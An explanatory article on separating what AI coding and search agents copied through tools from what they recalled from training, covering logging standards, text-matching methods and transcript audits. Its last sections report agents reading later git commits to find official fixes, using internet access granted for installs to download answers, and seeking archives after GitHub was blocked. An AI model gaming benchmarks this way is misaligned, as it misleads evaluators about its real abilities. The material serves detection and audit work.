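# How to tell what an AI agent copied through its tools from what it reproduced from its weights

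## What it means for an output to come from a tool or from the weights

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "agentic" for systems that act on their own, using tools and taking several actions in sequence, unlike a plain chatbot, which returns one response to one prompt. A coding agent, for instance, receives a bug report, opens files, runs commands, edits the code and runs the tests. At each step, the language model continues the text so far. Sometimes it writes a tool call, which is a request to search the web, open a page, read a file or run a command. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The run's transcript is the ordered record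 of messages, calls and results.

A model's output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training fixed and that determine how the model responds. The context is all the text in front of the model while it writes, including its instructions, its own earlier messages and everything the tools have returned. *RoDeL* (2026), a paper on storing documents in models, starts from the premise that a model can hold a passage either as text in its context or in its parameters, which is another name for the weights. The facts and text a model can produce from its weights alone are called its parametric memory. A paragraph or a function in an agent's finished work may therefore have come through a tool a minute earlier or from training many months before, and it often looks the same either way.

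An agent can reproduce text from its weights without calling a tool, but tools can also bring text into its context in many ways. A web search returns snippets, and opening a result brings in the whole page. The agent can also read local files and the history of a code repository, which is the record of past changes kept by the version-control program git. Some agents save notes and reread them in a later session, or receive messages from other agents. The task's own text can also contain the solution, which is easy to overlook. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) reports on a manual check of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. For 37 of them, the solution was already in the bug report or in the online discussion beneath it.

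The agent may also have worked the answer out instead of copying or recalling it. A model uses its weights to produce everything it writes, including answers it works out, so "from the weights" has to mean more narrowly that the model reproduced a particular text or fact stored during training, not that it used a general skill such as writing Python.

### One bug and the routes to its fix

*ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None* (Augustin, 2019) reports a bug in the login code of Django, a Python web framework. The function queried the database even when it had received no username. Django fixed this with two lines that make the function return immediately if the username or password is missing. The bug later became a task in SWE-bench Verified, where the agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check the result.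 Suppose an agent submits those two lines today.

An agent that writes the right code may have recalled it from its weights. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a prompt that gave the model GPT-5.2 a task's identifier and part of its title, and asked for the code change. GPT-5.2 completed the title, named the right file and method, and wrote the right condition, including a password check that the prompt had not mentioned. OpenAI calls this the exact patch, but GPT-5.2 put the new lines at the top of the function, above the code that looks for a login name under another field, such as an email address. The function would therefore refuse every login from a program that passes the name that way. The condition and its file were in the weights, or close to it, but the position of the new lines was not.

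The agent may instead have found the repair in the repository's history, if its copy includes changes made after the bug report. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that did this with a different bug, in a Go package called bluemonday. The agent searched the history once, by issue number, opened the commit (a recorded change) that had repaired the bug, and then made edits that match it almost line for line. The paper adds that a developer with the same assignment would do the same.

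The agent may instead have gone to the web. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's analysis from the coding-tool company Cursor, shows the command one agent used to list the files changed by a merged fix on the code-hosting site GitHub. The response to such a request also contains the changes themselves.

The agent could just as plausibly have derived the fix itself. Anyone who reads the function can see that the rest of it does nothing useful if the username is missing, and returning early is the obvious fix. A two-line fix can't vary much, so a perfect match with the published one is weak evidence of copying of any kind.

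A model could also copy the fix for this bug from its prompt, because Augustin suggested the two lines in the bug report itself, with a comment marking where in the function they belong. In *Cross-Context Verification*, a study of nine SWE-bench problems, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 solve this one in five separate sessions from the issue text alone. The five patches were identical and matched the published fix, and each came within seconds and without any preliminary analysis. Song classes this as memorised, on the assumption that recall yields the same text every time while reasoning varies. But copying the two lines from the prompt would be equally fast and uniform, so Song's test cannot distinguish recall from copying for this bug. The report doesn't give the path of the file to change, but general familiarity with Django would be enough to supply it.

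### Exposure, memorisation and dependence

Arguments over a case like this tend to confuse claims that need different evidence. Exposure means that the source text was in the agent's context before it wrote the output. This is a fact about one run, and a complete transcript is enough to establish whether it happened. Memorisation means that the model's weights store the text in a form the model can reproduce, regardless of what happened in the run. A model doesn't necessarily memorise a text just because it was in the training data. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) tested three fairly small models on names from Wikipedia, a standard source of training data, and the models could recall only about half of them.

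People usually want to know whether an output depended on a source, meaning that it would have been different had the source been absent or different. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) defines a version of this for training sources. Suppose a model gives the diameter of the moon as "3,475 kilometers", and a second model is trained on the same data minus one document. The document contributed to the first model's answer if the second model answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it answers "3,475,000 meters", which has the same content. The definition therefore needs a standard for when two outputs count as the same. The choice of standard matters a good deal for code, where renaming a variable changes the text but not the behaviour.

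Let *M(c, w)* be the output of a model with weights *w* in context *c*. The output depends on a page in the context if removing the page from *c* changes *M(c, w)*. It depends on a training document if weights trained without that document, *w′*, give a different output, *M(c, w′)*. A language model's output is usually partly random, so in practice we compare how often an output appears with and without the source.

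An agent can open a page and make no use of it, so a retrieved source did not necessarily contribute to the output. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of agents that search the web, counted supporting evidence as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within three rounds of being retrieved. By that measure, four models used between 24.7% and 32.2% of the supporting evidence they retrieved. The measure is rough, since a model can mention a passage without relying on it, or use it only after the three rounds have passed. Still, the figures suggest that a log showing that an agent opened the right page is not enough to establish that it used the page. Similarly, a model that could have recited a passage from memory may have copied it from an open file.

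A source supports an output if it agrees with it, whether or not the output came from it. Worledge and colleagues call the search for agreeing sources corroborative attribution and the search for sources that shaped the output contributive attribution. They note that the corroborating sources for a sentence are the same whichever model wrote it. An agent could recall the Django fix, look up the commit afterwards and cite it. The citation would be accurate but would wrongly suggest that the agent got the fix from the lookup.

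### When the text is in both places

Exposure and memorisation can each hold or fail, which gives four combinations. Derivation remains possible in all of them.

| | The weights can produce the text | The weights cannot produce the text |
|---|---|---|
| **The text was in the context** | Copied, recalled, both at once, or derived. Example: the agent opened the commit, and the model can also write the fix with no tools. | Copied or derived. Example: a fix published after training ended, which the agent found on the web. |
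| **The text was not in the context** | Recalled or derived. Example: GPT-5.2 writing the Django fix from a fragment of the title. | Derived, or a lucky guess. Example: a bug that nobody has fixed yet. |

When only one store holds the text, the model may still have derived the text rather than taken it from that store, and odd details can settle the question. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, prompted with one problem from the coding test HumanEval, solved it and then wrote out the next four problems, which were nowhere in its input. One of them includes the original's misspelling "examble", which the model would not have produced by deriving the text itself.

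The combination in the top left is the hard one because the test for dependence fails there. The model can still write the fix from memory if the page is removed from the context, and can still copy it from the page if the fix is removed from the weights. Removing either source alone leaves the output unchanged, so by the definition above the output depends on neither, although it might never have appeared if both were removed. Philosophers call this overdetermination, in which two causes are each sufficient without the other.

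An answer's source is easier to identify when the context and the weights disagree. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) uses prompts in which the context describes something as purple but the weights favour green, so the colour in the answer points to the source. An agent looking up well-known facts will often read accurate pages that match its weights, and then the answer doesn't indicate which source it used.

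Researchers who need clean cases often try to avoid the overlap. To build examples with known origins, Brink and colleagues first tested whether a model could recall a name without its passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage so that only memory could supply it; otherwise they left it in. When in doubt, they preferred to discard an example rather than keep one that might draw on both sources. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a study of how to divide work among search agents, reduced the overlap through its choice of model. On 3,869 questions with no documents supplied, DeepSeek gave exactly the right answer 36.65% of the time and the smaller Qwen3-32B 18.58%. The study used Qwen to write the final answers, reasoning that its correct answers would then reflect the evidence the agents had found. Some overlap remained, because Qwen could already answer nearly one question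 in five without documents.

### How the routes mix

An agent usually draws on both its tools and its weights within a single run. *LiveBrowseComp* traced the key information in each search query to where it first appeared. For every model tested, more than half of the queries started from something that appeared in the model's own reasoning before it appeared in any retrieved document, and in later rounds the share passed 60%. Some of these ideas may have been new inferences from the question's clues, but many were probably memories, since one of the models, MiniMax M2.5, could answer 44.5% of the questions at least once in four attempts with no tools or documents. When an agent works from memory in this way, it recalls a candidate answer, searches for it by name and finds a page that confirms it. The transcript then shows a search, a page and a matching answer, in the same order as if the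 agent had learned the answer from the page.

Memory can also guide derivation, as when a model writes new code to meet a specification it remembers. On another Django task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that an `edit_only` parameter had been added around version 4.1. The task description did not explicitly require the parameter, but the hidden tests did.

Finding that a text was in the context or in the weights identifies its last location, which may not be its origin. An agent that writes down a recalled fact in one session and rereads the file in the next has technically got the fact from a tool. A message from another agent may likewise contain facts which that agent recalled. Text can also move from a document into the weights. The method in *RoDeL* writes a document into a small add-on to the weights, and the model then answers questions about it without the document in the context.

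### Two kinds of contamination, and what turns on them

People who build benchmarks, the standard task sets developers use to compare models, make the same distinction between two kinds of contamination. Training-time contamination means that test questions or answers were in the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a task that asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and sets no limits on the voices. When prompted to list its instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro included all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. Run-time contamination means that the agent's tools can reach the answer during the test, and it is called search-time contamination when they do so through a web search. CAISI, the AI centre of the US standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction and points out that leaks during a test can affect even tasks newer than the model. The two kinds need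 different remedies, because cutting off the internet and deleting the repository's history does nothing about memorised answers, and a task written after training ended is still exposed if someone has posted the solution. Mohl and colleagues call both kinds "ground truth access", which suits their purpose of finding invalid test results but doesn't distinguish answers that came through tools from those that came from the weights.

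What a score means depends on which of these routes the agent took. A pass on the Django task is evidence of how the agent would do on unsolved bugs only if it derived the fix itself, and OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results because gains on it increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. Retrieval is sometimes acceptable. Jain allows that some tests are meant to measure how well an agent uses the material around it, and an employer may be glad of an agent that finds an existing fix. Responsibility for copied material also depends on the route. If the agent took a passage from a page, the people who ran it could use the transcript to identify the page and its licence and check both. If the passage came from the weights, the developer chose the training data, and the user may have had no sign that the text was someone else's. The route matters for errors too.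 Brink and colleagues cite Air Canada, which had to answer for a refund rule that its chatbot had made up, and argue that knowing where the answer came from would have let the airline check it against its actual policy.

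## Logging what the agent read and matching it to what it wrote

An agent's transcript can help show where a passage came from only if it includes the text the agent read. The software around an agent usually doesn't save all of that text. Even when it does, someone has to compare the text with the output and decide how similar they must be to count as copying.

### What the log has to contain

Developers mostly keep logs to find faults and control costs, for which it's enough to know that the agent called a search tool at 10:14 and that the call took two seconds. Tracing where the agent's text came from requires the exact text the tool returned. A page's address isn't enough, because the page may change the next day. Files can change within a single run, often because the agent edits them, so the log should record the version of each file the agent reads as well as its path.

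Suppose an agent working on the Django login bug opens the file with the faulty function. An adequate log entry could look like this, with the long values cut short:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T10:14:07Z",
  "gen_ai.agent.id": "main",
  "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
  "gen_ai.tool.name": "read_file",
  "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "call_17",
  "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments": {"path": "django/contrib/auth/backends.py"},
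  "gen_ai.tool.call.result": "from django.contrib.auth import ...",
  "file_commit": "4b1d...",
  "result_sha256": "9f2c...",
  "characters_returned": 8412,
  "characters_passed_to_model": 8412,
  "first_model_call": 18
}
```

The names that begin with `gen_ai` come from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. The other names are illustrative. The field ending in `sha256` holds a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the text changes. Anyone with a saved copy of the file can recompute the hash to check that the copy is what the agent read. A hash can't replace the text, though, because you can't search it for a sentence that matches what the agent wrote.

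The log records two character counts because agent software often shortens a long result before adding it to the context, and the model can't copy a sentence from the part that the software cut. The last field identifies the first model call that included the text. If the model wrote a phrase before any tool returned it, the phrase did not come from a tool result.

A log also depends on the honesty of whoever keeps it, because an operator who can change the stored text can recompute the hash to match. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on tracing evidence through agent runs, found little reporting of any protection against this. The systems it reviewed write to logs that the operator could later edit, shorten or reorder. Such logs are good enough for debugging, but not when the reader and the operator are on opposite sides, as they may be in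 a dispute like the one over the Python library chardet, where an access log is part of the evidence. As one remedy, the survey considers committing in advance only to the structure and order of the trace, which might expose deletions without disclosing private content.

### The standards in use

OpenTelemetry divides a program's work into timed steps called spans. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives each tool call its own span and recommends recording the tool's name, but makes the call's arguments and result opt-in. Software that follows the conventions also leaves out the model's instructions, inputs and outputs by default, since these are often large and may contain private data. For production systems where size or privacy is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it in the log, though it has yet to define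 a common way to write those references. In *Gen AI*, its list of field names, OpenTelemetry asks for only an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document. A company can therefore follow the conventions and have a log with no text to compare with what the agent wrote, although legal duties may require it to keep more.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes the most useful field for provenance, which holds the messages sent to the model in the order they were sent. If developers turn it on for every model call, they get most of the context directly and don't have to rebuild it from separate tool results. This field is also opt-in, and the software may filter or shorten the messages. The conventions are still changing. According to TrueFoundry, a software vendor, they now cover memory operations but still have the status "Development".

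W3C PROV is an older World Wide Web Consortium standard for describing how a piece of data came about. Its three basic classes are entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or programs responsible). Named relations connect them. For example, an activity "used" one entity, and another entity "was generated by" the activity. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard with classes for AI agents, tool executions, model invocations, prompts and responses. Its software wraps the model call and saves the prompt, the response, the model's name and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is.

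Souza and colleagues tried this on a planned metal 3D-printing workflow in which an agent uses GPT-4o to choose the control settings for each layer. Each decision feeds into the next, so one wrong answer can spoil later layers. The links let an engineer who finds a bad decision trace it back to the prompts, inputs and earlier decisions behind it.

A provenance graph narrows the search for a source but can't show whether the content came from the context or the weights. PROV-AGENT links every model invocation to both its prompt and its model, whichever of the two supplied the content. The graph also treats the prompt as one object, so it doesn't show which sentence in a long prompt influenced the response.

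Wang and colleagues explain why more detailed logging would not fix this. They sort the links in a provenance record by how each came about. An instrumented link is recorded by the software as it happens, such as the link between a tool call and its output. An inferred link is one that a person or model adds afterwards, by judgement or experiment. A declared link is the agent's own claim, such as a citation. Dependence is always inferred, because even a very detailed log records only what happened, and dependence concerns what would have happened otherwise. They therefore advise developers who want auditable agents to log at the level of steps and to spend the rest of the budget on the ability to replay runs and on people who judge whether sources support claims.

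It is also hard to check whether a method gets the links right. None of the 25 benchmark entries in the survey's catalogue tests the whole chain from evidence to final answer. Wang and colleagues point out that annotators can reasonably disagree about a single run, for instance over whether a passage that was present but unnecessary counts as a dependency. This is the overdetermined case again, and it leaves even the correct label uncertain.

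### Where the record breaks

When a tool such as search runs on the provider's servers, the customer can log only what the provider sends back, which may be less than the model read. Anthropic, for example, distinguishes client tools, which the customer's application runs, from server tools, which Anthropic runs (quoted in Solozobov, 2026, *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*).

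Trace formats also differ in how completely they record a run. Solozobov compared six formats on seven kinds of information an investigator might want, and they scored between 42.9% and 85.7% on a strict measure of completeness. The only consistent gap was the model's reasoning. The ranking could easily change with real data, because this was a small pilot with one annotator and one worked example per format, and the examples were demonstrations rather than records of real runs.

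When an agent hands parts of its task to subagents, it may receive only their reports. A search of the main agent's log then finds the reports but not the pages behind them, which are in the subagents' logs. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that each write their own log of model and tool calls. To follow one request through the system, an engineer has to join the logs of all the agents it reached. The paper notes that passing a shared trace identifier with the messages between agents would make this straightforward.

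Long runs also lose text when the context gets too full and the software replaces older material with a summary, a step known as compaction. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported incident in which an assistant deleted business emails after compaction had dropped the instruction not to delete them. A provenance log needs the removed text, the summary and the time of the change. *TRACER* (2026), a paper on what agents should keep in context, proposes tagging each removed passage with a signature of its content. A program can then compare later tool calls with the signatures and flag those that seem to fetch the same material again. The paper does not establish how accurate this matching is and advises developers to measure the error rates on labelled calls.

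Logging when text leaves the context can help show whether the model copied a sentence or reproduced it from its weights. Suppose the final answer contains a long sentence from a web page, word for word, but the page left the context 20 steps earlier and the sentence doesn't appear in the summary or anything else still in the context. The model can't have copied the sentence at that point, so the sentence probably came from the weights, unless the log is incomplete. If the log recorded only tool calls, the sentence would look copied, because the agent opened the page and later wrote the sentence.

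Saved memory makes copying harder to trace across sessions. An agent may read a page on Monday, save one line about it, and use that line on Friday. Friday's log shows a memory lookup but not the page. Telemetry fields from Latitude, a monitoring software provider, include the search query, the number of records affected or returned, and each record's identifier and content. These fields record what the agent retrieved from memory. Wang and colleagues argue that, to trace a memory further, each write should also record the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence and what the agent did to the text. They would store raw observations, extracted facts and inferences separately. Without this information, nobody can tell whether the agent copied a saved line from a source or recalled it from its weights. The memory systems in their survey mostly aim to improve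 recall or personalisation and offer limited support for tracing origins.

### Matching the output to the logged text

The simplest way to match the output to a logged text is to find the longest exact run of words or characters that appears in both. This is quick to compute and easy for a person to check. Length alone is a poor guide to whether the agent copied the text, since an odd detail like the misspelling "examble" is stronger evidence than a long run of standard code.

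Edit distance allows for small changes. It counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, so `username` and `user_name` are one edit apart. Programs usually scale the count by the length of the text. The measure works for light editing but fails when a writer reorders a sentence or uses different words.

Embeddings handle rewording better. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Programs compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. But "3,475 kilometres" and "3,745 kilometres" may score close to 1 even though one figure is wrong, so embeddings can miss the small details that best identify a source.

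How much these methods can find depends on how the agent used the text. *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the paper on context retention, distinguishes quotation, compression and inference. Exact matching finds quotations, and embeddings can find compression, where the agent condenses a passage faithfully. Inference may leave nothing to match. For example, if an agent reads prices on two pages and reports the difference, that number appears on neither page.

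Yu and colleagues have the model record, as it writes each sentence, which tool result supports it, and they then check the records. Each sentence needs at least one record, so a sentence the model recalled from its weights can pass only if the model attaches a tool result that supports it. That record correctly shows that the sentence is supported but gives the wrong origin for it.

### How LMLineage assigns a sentence to a source

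LMLineage, a system from Lenovo's security lab, does the matching automatically. It runs beside the agent, receives a copy of each message and tool result, and needs no access to the weights and no further calls to the model. For each sentence in the output, it takes these steps:

1. It splits the sentence and every input document into words, and computes the cosine similarity between each word of the sentence and each word of the document.
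2. In each document, it looks for the window, or run of consecutive words, that best covers the sentence. For every word in the sentence it takes the closest word in the window, averages these similarities, and multiplies the average by the square root of the window's length. It starts from several promising places and adjusts the window until the score settles.
3. It computes one embedding for the whole sentence and one for the best window in each document, and takes their cosine similarity, *Sim*.
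4. It chooses the document with the highest *Sim* as the main source.
5. The sentence inherits the source labels of the text in the window. Each label has a confidence *c*, which is 1 for new input, and the program multiplies it by *Sim*. It assigns whatever is left to the model: *c*(model) = 1 − Σ(*c* × *Sim*).

The score in the second step would always favour a longer window if nothing else limited its length, because an extra word can't make the closest match worse and also raises the square root. The search must therefore limit the length some other way, and the paper's estimate of the computation needed does assume windows about as long as the sentence.

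The last step matters most for distinguishing text the agent copied through its tools from text it reproduced from its weights. In one recorded session, LMLineage attributed a sentence 72% to the user's prompt and 28% to the model. For new input with a single label, the 72% means only that the cosine similarity was 0.72, and the 28% doesn't measure anything in the weights. A faithful paraphrase that took every fact from the prompt could get the same split.

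The model's share can also grow even when the model recalls nothing new. Suppose the agent paraphrases a page with a similarity of 0.7, and later paraphrases that paraphrase with a similarity of 0.8. The page's share falls to 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and the model's rises from 0.30 to 0.44, although all the content still comes from the page.

### How well the matching worked

Hou and colleagues built their test from ten questions in Chinese about everyday subjects such as travel and office work. Each question came with three web pages and an answer from Qwen3.6-35B. The answers contained 71 sentences in all. A large reasoning model first labeled each sentence by source (the user's prompt, the web or Qwen itself), and an annotator then reviewed the labels.

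The answers were mostly paraphrase, and matching them by wording failed. The scaled edit-distance score was about 0.05 and a keyword score about 0.03, far below the thresholds of 0.51 and 0.80 that other researchers use to detect plagiarism and duplicates. Hou and colleagues also replaced words at random. With 75% replaced, the wording measures fell from 1.00 to 0.26, while the embedding similarity fell only to 0.95. They present this as a strength of embeddings, but it is also a risk, because a sentence with three quarters of its words replaced at random no longer has the same content, and anyone relying on the 0.95 score would still credit almost all of it to the source.

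For the main comparison, three other models answered the same questions. The window method was then compared with line matching, which checks each output sentence against every input sentence and picks the closest.

| Model that wrote the answers | Sentences | Accuracy, window method | Accuracy, line matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 63 | 0.794 | 0.413 |
| qwen3.8-27b | 65 | 0.723 | 0.508 |
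| deepseek-v4-flash | 70 | 0.657 | 0.571 |

Hou and colleagues blame the lower figures on the number of comparisons. A typical case had two or three sentences in the user's prompt and between 1,000 and 6,000 on the web page. If each unrelated sentence independently has a one in a thousand chance of looking like a good match, three sentences produce a false match about 0.3% of the time, and 3,000 sentences about 95% of the time. Line matching therefore favours the web page because it is longer. The window method selects only one candidate per document, which makes the final comparison fairer. It probably doesn't remove the bias, since the candidate from a long page is already the best of many.

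This explanation is plausible, but the results only partly support it. A method that leans towards attributing sentences to the web should also catch more of the sentences that came from there. Line matching did so for only one of the three models and tied with the window method on the other two. The share of web sentences found was always 0.60, 0.80 or 0.857, so each model may have had as few as five or seven such sentences.

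The test's labels were for Qwen3.6-35B's 71 sentences, and the paper doesn't explain how it applied them to differently worded answers from other models. Accuracy for gpt-4o-mini fell from 0.794 on single questions to between 0.55 and 0.63 in longer sessions built from the same questions. At this level of detail, the window method's confidence figures differed from the actual accuracy by about 45 percentage points on average, so a figure such as "72% from the user's prompt" isn't a reliable probability.

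The labels record whether the annotator found support for a sentence in the pages, which may differ from where the text came from, and a larger test would not fix this. The annotator saw the question, the pages and the answer, and was told to label a sentence "model" if it was the model's own synthesis "with no direct input support". Nobody checked whether the model could have written the sentence without the pages. If the model recalled a fact that was also on a page, the annotator would probably have labelled it "web", and LMLineage would have scored a point for agreeing. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well LMLineage reproduces judgements about support.

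### What a match or a remainder can establish

If an agent's output matches a text in its log, that is good evidence that the agent saw the text and wrote something similar, but it doesn't establish that the agent copied from it. The output of an agent that opened the Django commit would match it perfectly even if the agent had recalled the two lines from its weights or derived them itself.

Without rerunning the agent, an investigator can compare its output with similar pages that it never opened. If those match the output as well as the opened page does, the resemblance probably reflects the subject, or facts that appear on many sites, and is weak evidence that the agent copied from the opened page. If only the opened page matches, the evidence of copying is stronger, though the model may have memorised that page.

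Text that matches nothing in the log is harder to interpret. The agent may have recalled it, derived it, or paraphrased a source so freely that the program missed the link. A sentence that combines two pages may not closely resemble either, so LMLineage would assign much of it to the model. The source may also be missing from the log because a provider ran the search or a subagent read the page. LMLineage calls all of this text "model knowledge", but failing to find a source doesn't show that the text came from the weights.

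Finding no match in the logs is much more informative when the agent's text is long, distinctive and identical to something published, because the agent is then unlikely to have derived the text or loosely paraphrased something it read. If the investigator also has everything that went into the context, including the system's instructions and any saved memory, the weights are the only likely source left.

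## What audits of agent transcripts have found

Matching software can find a published text in an agent's log, but an auditor also considers when the text arrived. The auditor, a person or a model, reads the transcript in order, looks for when the answer entered the context, checks what the agent had already written by then, and labels the run. Most published audits come from people who run benchmarks and want to know which passing runs to discard. They usually investigate whether the agent broke the test's rules rather than where its text came from.

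### How an audit works

Suppose an agent working on the Django login bug edits the faulty function at step 6 and opens the published fix at step 9. It can't have copied that edit from the fix it opened later, though the fix may have influenced its later changes. If it had opened the fix at step 5, it could have copied it, and the auditor would have to compare the edit with the fix. The auditor should also read the task before the tool calls, because this bug's report already contains the fix.

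The simplest audits look only for suspicious commands. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes one for coding agents whose settings can't fully disable `git log` and `git show`, two commands that display a repository's past changes. If either command appears in the transcript of a passing run, the audit counts the run as failed. This rule is easy to apply, but it ignores what the commands returned. It can fail an agent that ran `git log` to learn when a function last changed and saw nothing newer than the bug. It can also miss an agent that reached the fix with a command that isn't on the list. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) sorts the commands agents use to hunt for a fix into 15 patterns, several of which involve neither `git log` nor `git show`.

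A model can read the results as well as the commands. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three different models review each transcript. Each reviewer gets the task's score, the intended solution and a list of the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to count and what to leave out. It returns any labels that apply, each with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers. CAISI averages the confidence scores and reports a detection if the average is at least 5.

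The message numbers let a person go straight to the disputed step. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and other bodies, recommends asking for such citations because reviewer models sometimes describe things that aren't in the transcript. It also recommends splitting long transcripts, since models tend to overlook material in the middle. Splitting can make sources harder to trace, because the page an agent read and the sentence it took from the page may end up in different pieces.

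### Whether the auditor should know the result

There is a good case for hiding from the auditor whether the run passed. The score has no bearing on whether the answer entered the context, and an auditor who knows a run passed may look harder for a leak or read an ambiguous step as copying. The audit would then find too many leaks among the passes and too few among the failures, and so exaggerate how much leaks help agents pass. Dubois and colleagues similarly advise that people who check an automated reviewer should ideally see neither the reviewer's labels nor the result the researcher expects.

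CAISI gives its reviewer models each run's score because it found that they struggled to work out from the transcript whether the run had succeeded. It wanted to identify cheating that led directly to a pass, and a reviewer can't apply that label without knowing the result. To keep the score from influencing the reviewer, the reviewer could first label when the answer appeared without seeing the score, and a program could add the score afterwards to identify such cheating.

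The intended solution is more useful to the auditor. CAISI's reviewers became much more reliable when they had it, particularly on security puzzles, where the answer can be hidden in many legitimate ways. CAISI suggests flagging every successful solution that differs from the intended one, as a deliberately broad first pass. That would catch an agent that tricked the tests, but it would miss one that copied the official fix, because its solution would match the intended one.

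### Checking the auditor against people

*Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), an audit of three open-weight models on coding tasks, used a panel of models as judges and found that they agreed with people 87.8% of the time. Whether that is good depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs contain a leak, and an auditor catches 40 of them but also flags 95 of the 950 clean runs. It agrees with people on 89.5% of the runs, but it misses a fifth of the leaks and fewer than a third of its flags are correct. An auditor that never flagged anything would agree on 95%. The 87.8% figure is more reassuring than this example because the judges found shortcuts to be widespread, but the rates of missed and false detections would be more informative.

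People often review only the transcripts that a model flags, which removes false alarms but can't reveal missed cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes such an audit on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript and flagged those in which the agent seemed to have found an answer on a page about the test. People reviewed all the flagged ones, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases as wrong. A better detection system later found three more cases, and the score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%.

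Dubois and colleagues recommend also reading a sample of the unflagged runs to find missed cases. Finding rare leaks this way requires a large sample. If people read 100 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and find no leak, the true rate among the unflagged runs could still be about 3% at 95% confidence, or nearly 40 runs on a benchmark of 1,266 questions. It is often more practical to start with a very broad filter, such as any use of the internet, and have people read everything it catches.

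### The history leak in SWE-bench Verified

According to CAISI's *Background*, users of SWE-bench Verified discovered in 2025 that agents could read later commits to the code they were repairing. This was possible because people build such tasks by copying a project's whole repository and resetting it to the commit just before the fix. The reset changes the files the agent sees, but git doesn't delete the later commits. If other branches or tags still point to them, a routine command that lists all history will display them. Otherwise, they remain in git's storage until someone prunes them.

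The benchmark's maintainers thought their code already hid the later history, and they patched it once they learned that it didn't. A complete repair has to remove every later branch and tag, git's record of where they used to point, and the stored commits themselves. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, removes all history after the original bug report and blocks network access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

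The benchmark's public repository holds the transcripts of leaderboard entries, so people could partly work out how much the leak had raised earlier scores. CAISI also searched its own logs, which covered 498 of the tasks with one run per model. Claude Opus 4 had opened some later commits, but never the official fix for the bug it was working on. In one run, it searched the history for a string of digits from the tests and found a later commit that changed the tests for the same problem. An auditor who looks only for the official fix would pass this run, although a changed test can reveal what the fix has to do.

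CAISI gave agents internet access so that they could install software, but in two successful runs OpenAI's o3 used it to find newer versions of the code. o3 wrote in its messages that it was downloading the change for "a lesson". People confirmed each successful case that CAISI reported, but CAISI warns that its system may have missed others.

### The same leak in other coding benchmarks

Poolside, a company that develops coding models, found the leak during training. Adams, Patankar and Martin report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the score of one of its models on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, jumped by 20% over a weekend to about 64%. No other benchmark showed the same jump. The test images contained later commits, and the model had learned to look for them. In the transcript they print, an agent searches all branches for the name of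 a function, reasoning that earlier work "might give us a reference implementation". It finds the commit with the fix and displays all of its changes, so the transcript clearly records that the agent was exposed to the solution.

Adams and colleagues found the same flaw in Multi-SWE-bench and in the code for building SWE-PolyBench's images, but not in the published images. SWE-bench Multilingual had a milder version because its makers had removed the other branches but left tags that could lead to the fix.

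When Poolside removed the later history, its agent looked for the fixes on GitHub, and when Poolside blocked GitHub, it tried web archives and package registries. Some searches were hard to classify. On a task to reproduce an image by ray tracing, the agent looked up similar problems and found smallpt, a small ray tracer, on its author's website. The program helped but wasn't a direct copy of the solution. The transcript shows that the agent saw smallpt, but it doesn't establish that the agent's solution depended on it. Adams and colleagues point out that good engineers also look for solved problems that resemble their own, and they decline to call this outright cheating.

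Datacurve, the company behind the coding benchmark DeepSWE, reviewed runs on SWE-Bench Pro and labeled passes "CHEATED" when the agent had read the answer. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each received this label on more than 12% of their reviewed runs, while most models ignored the repository's history.

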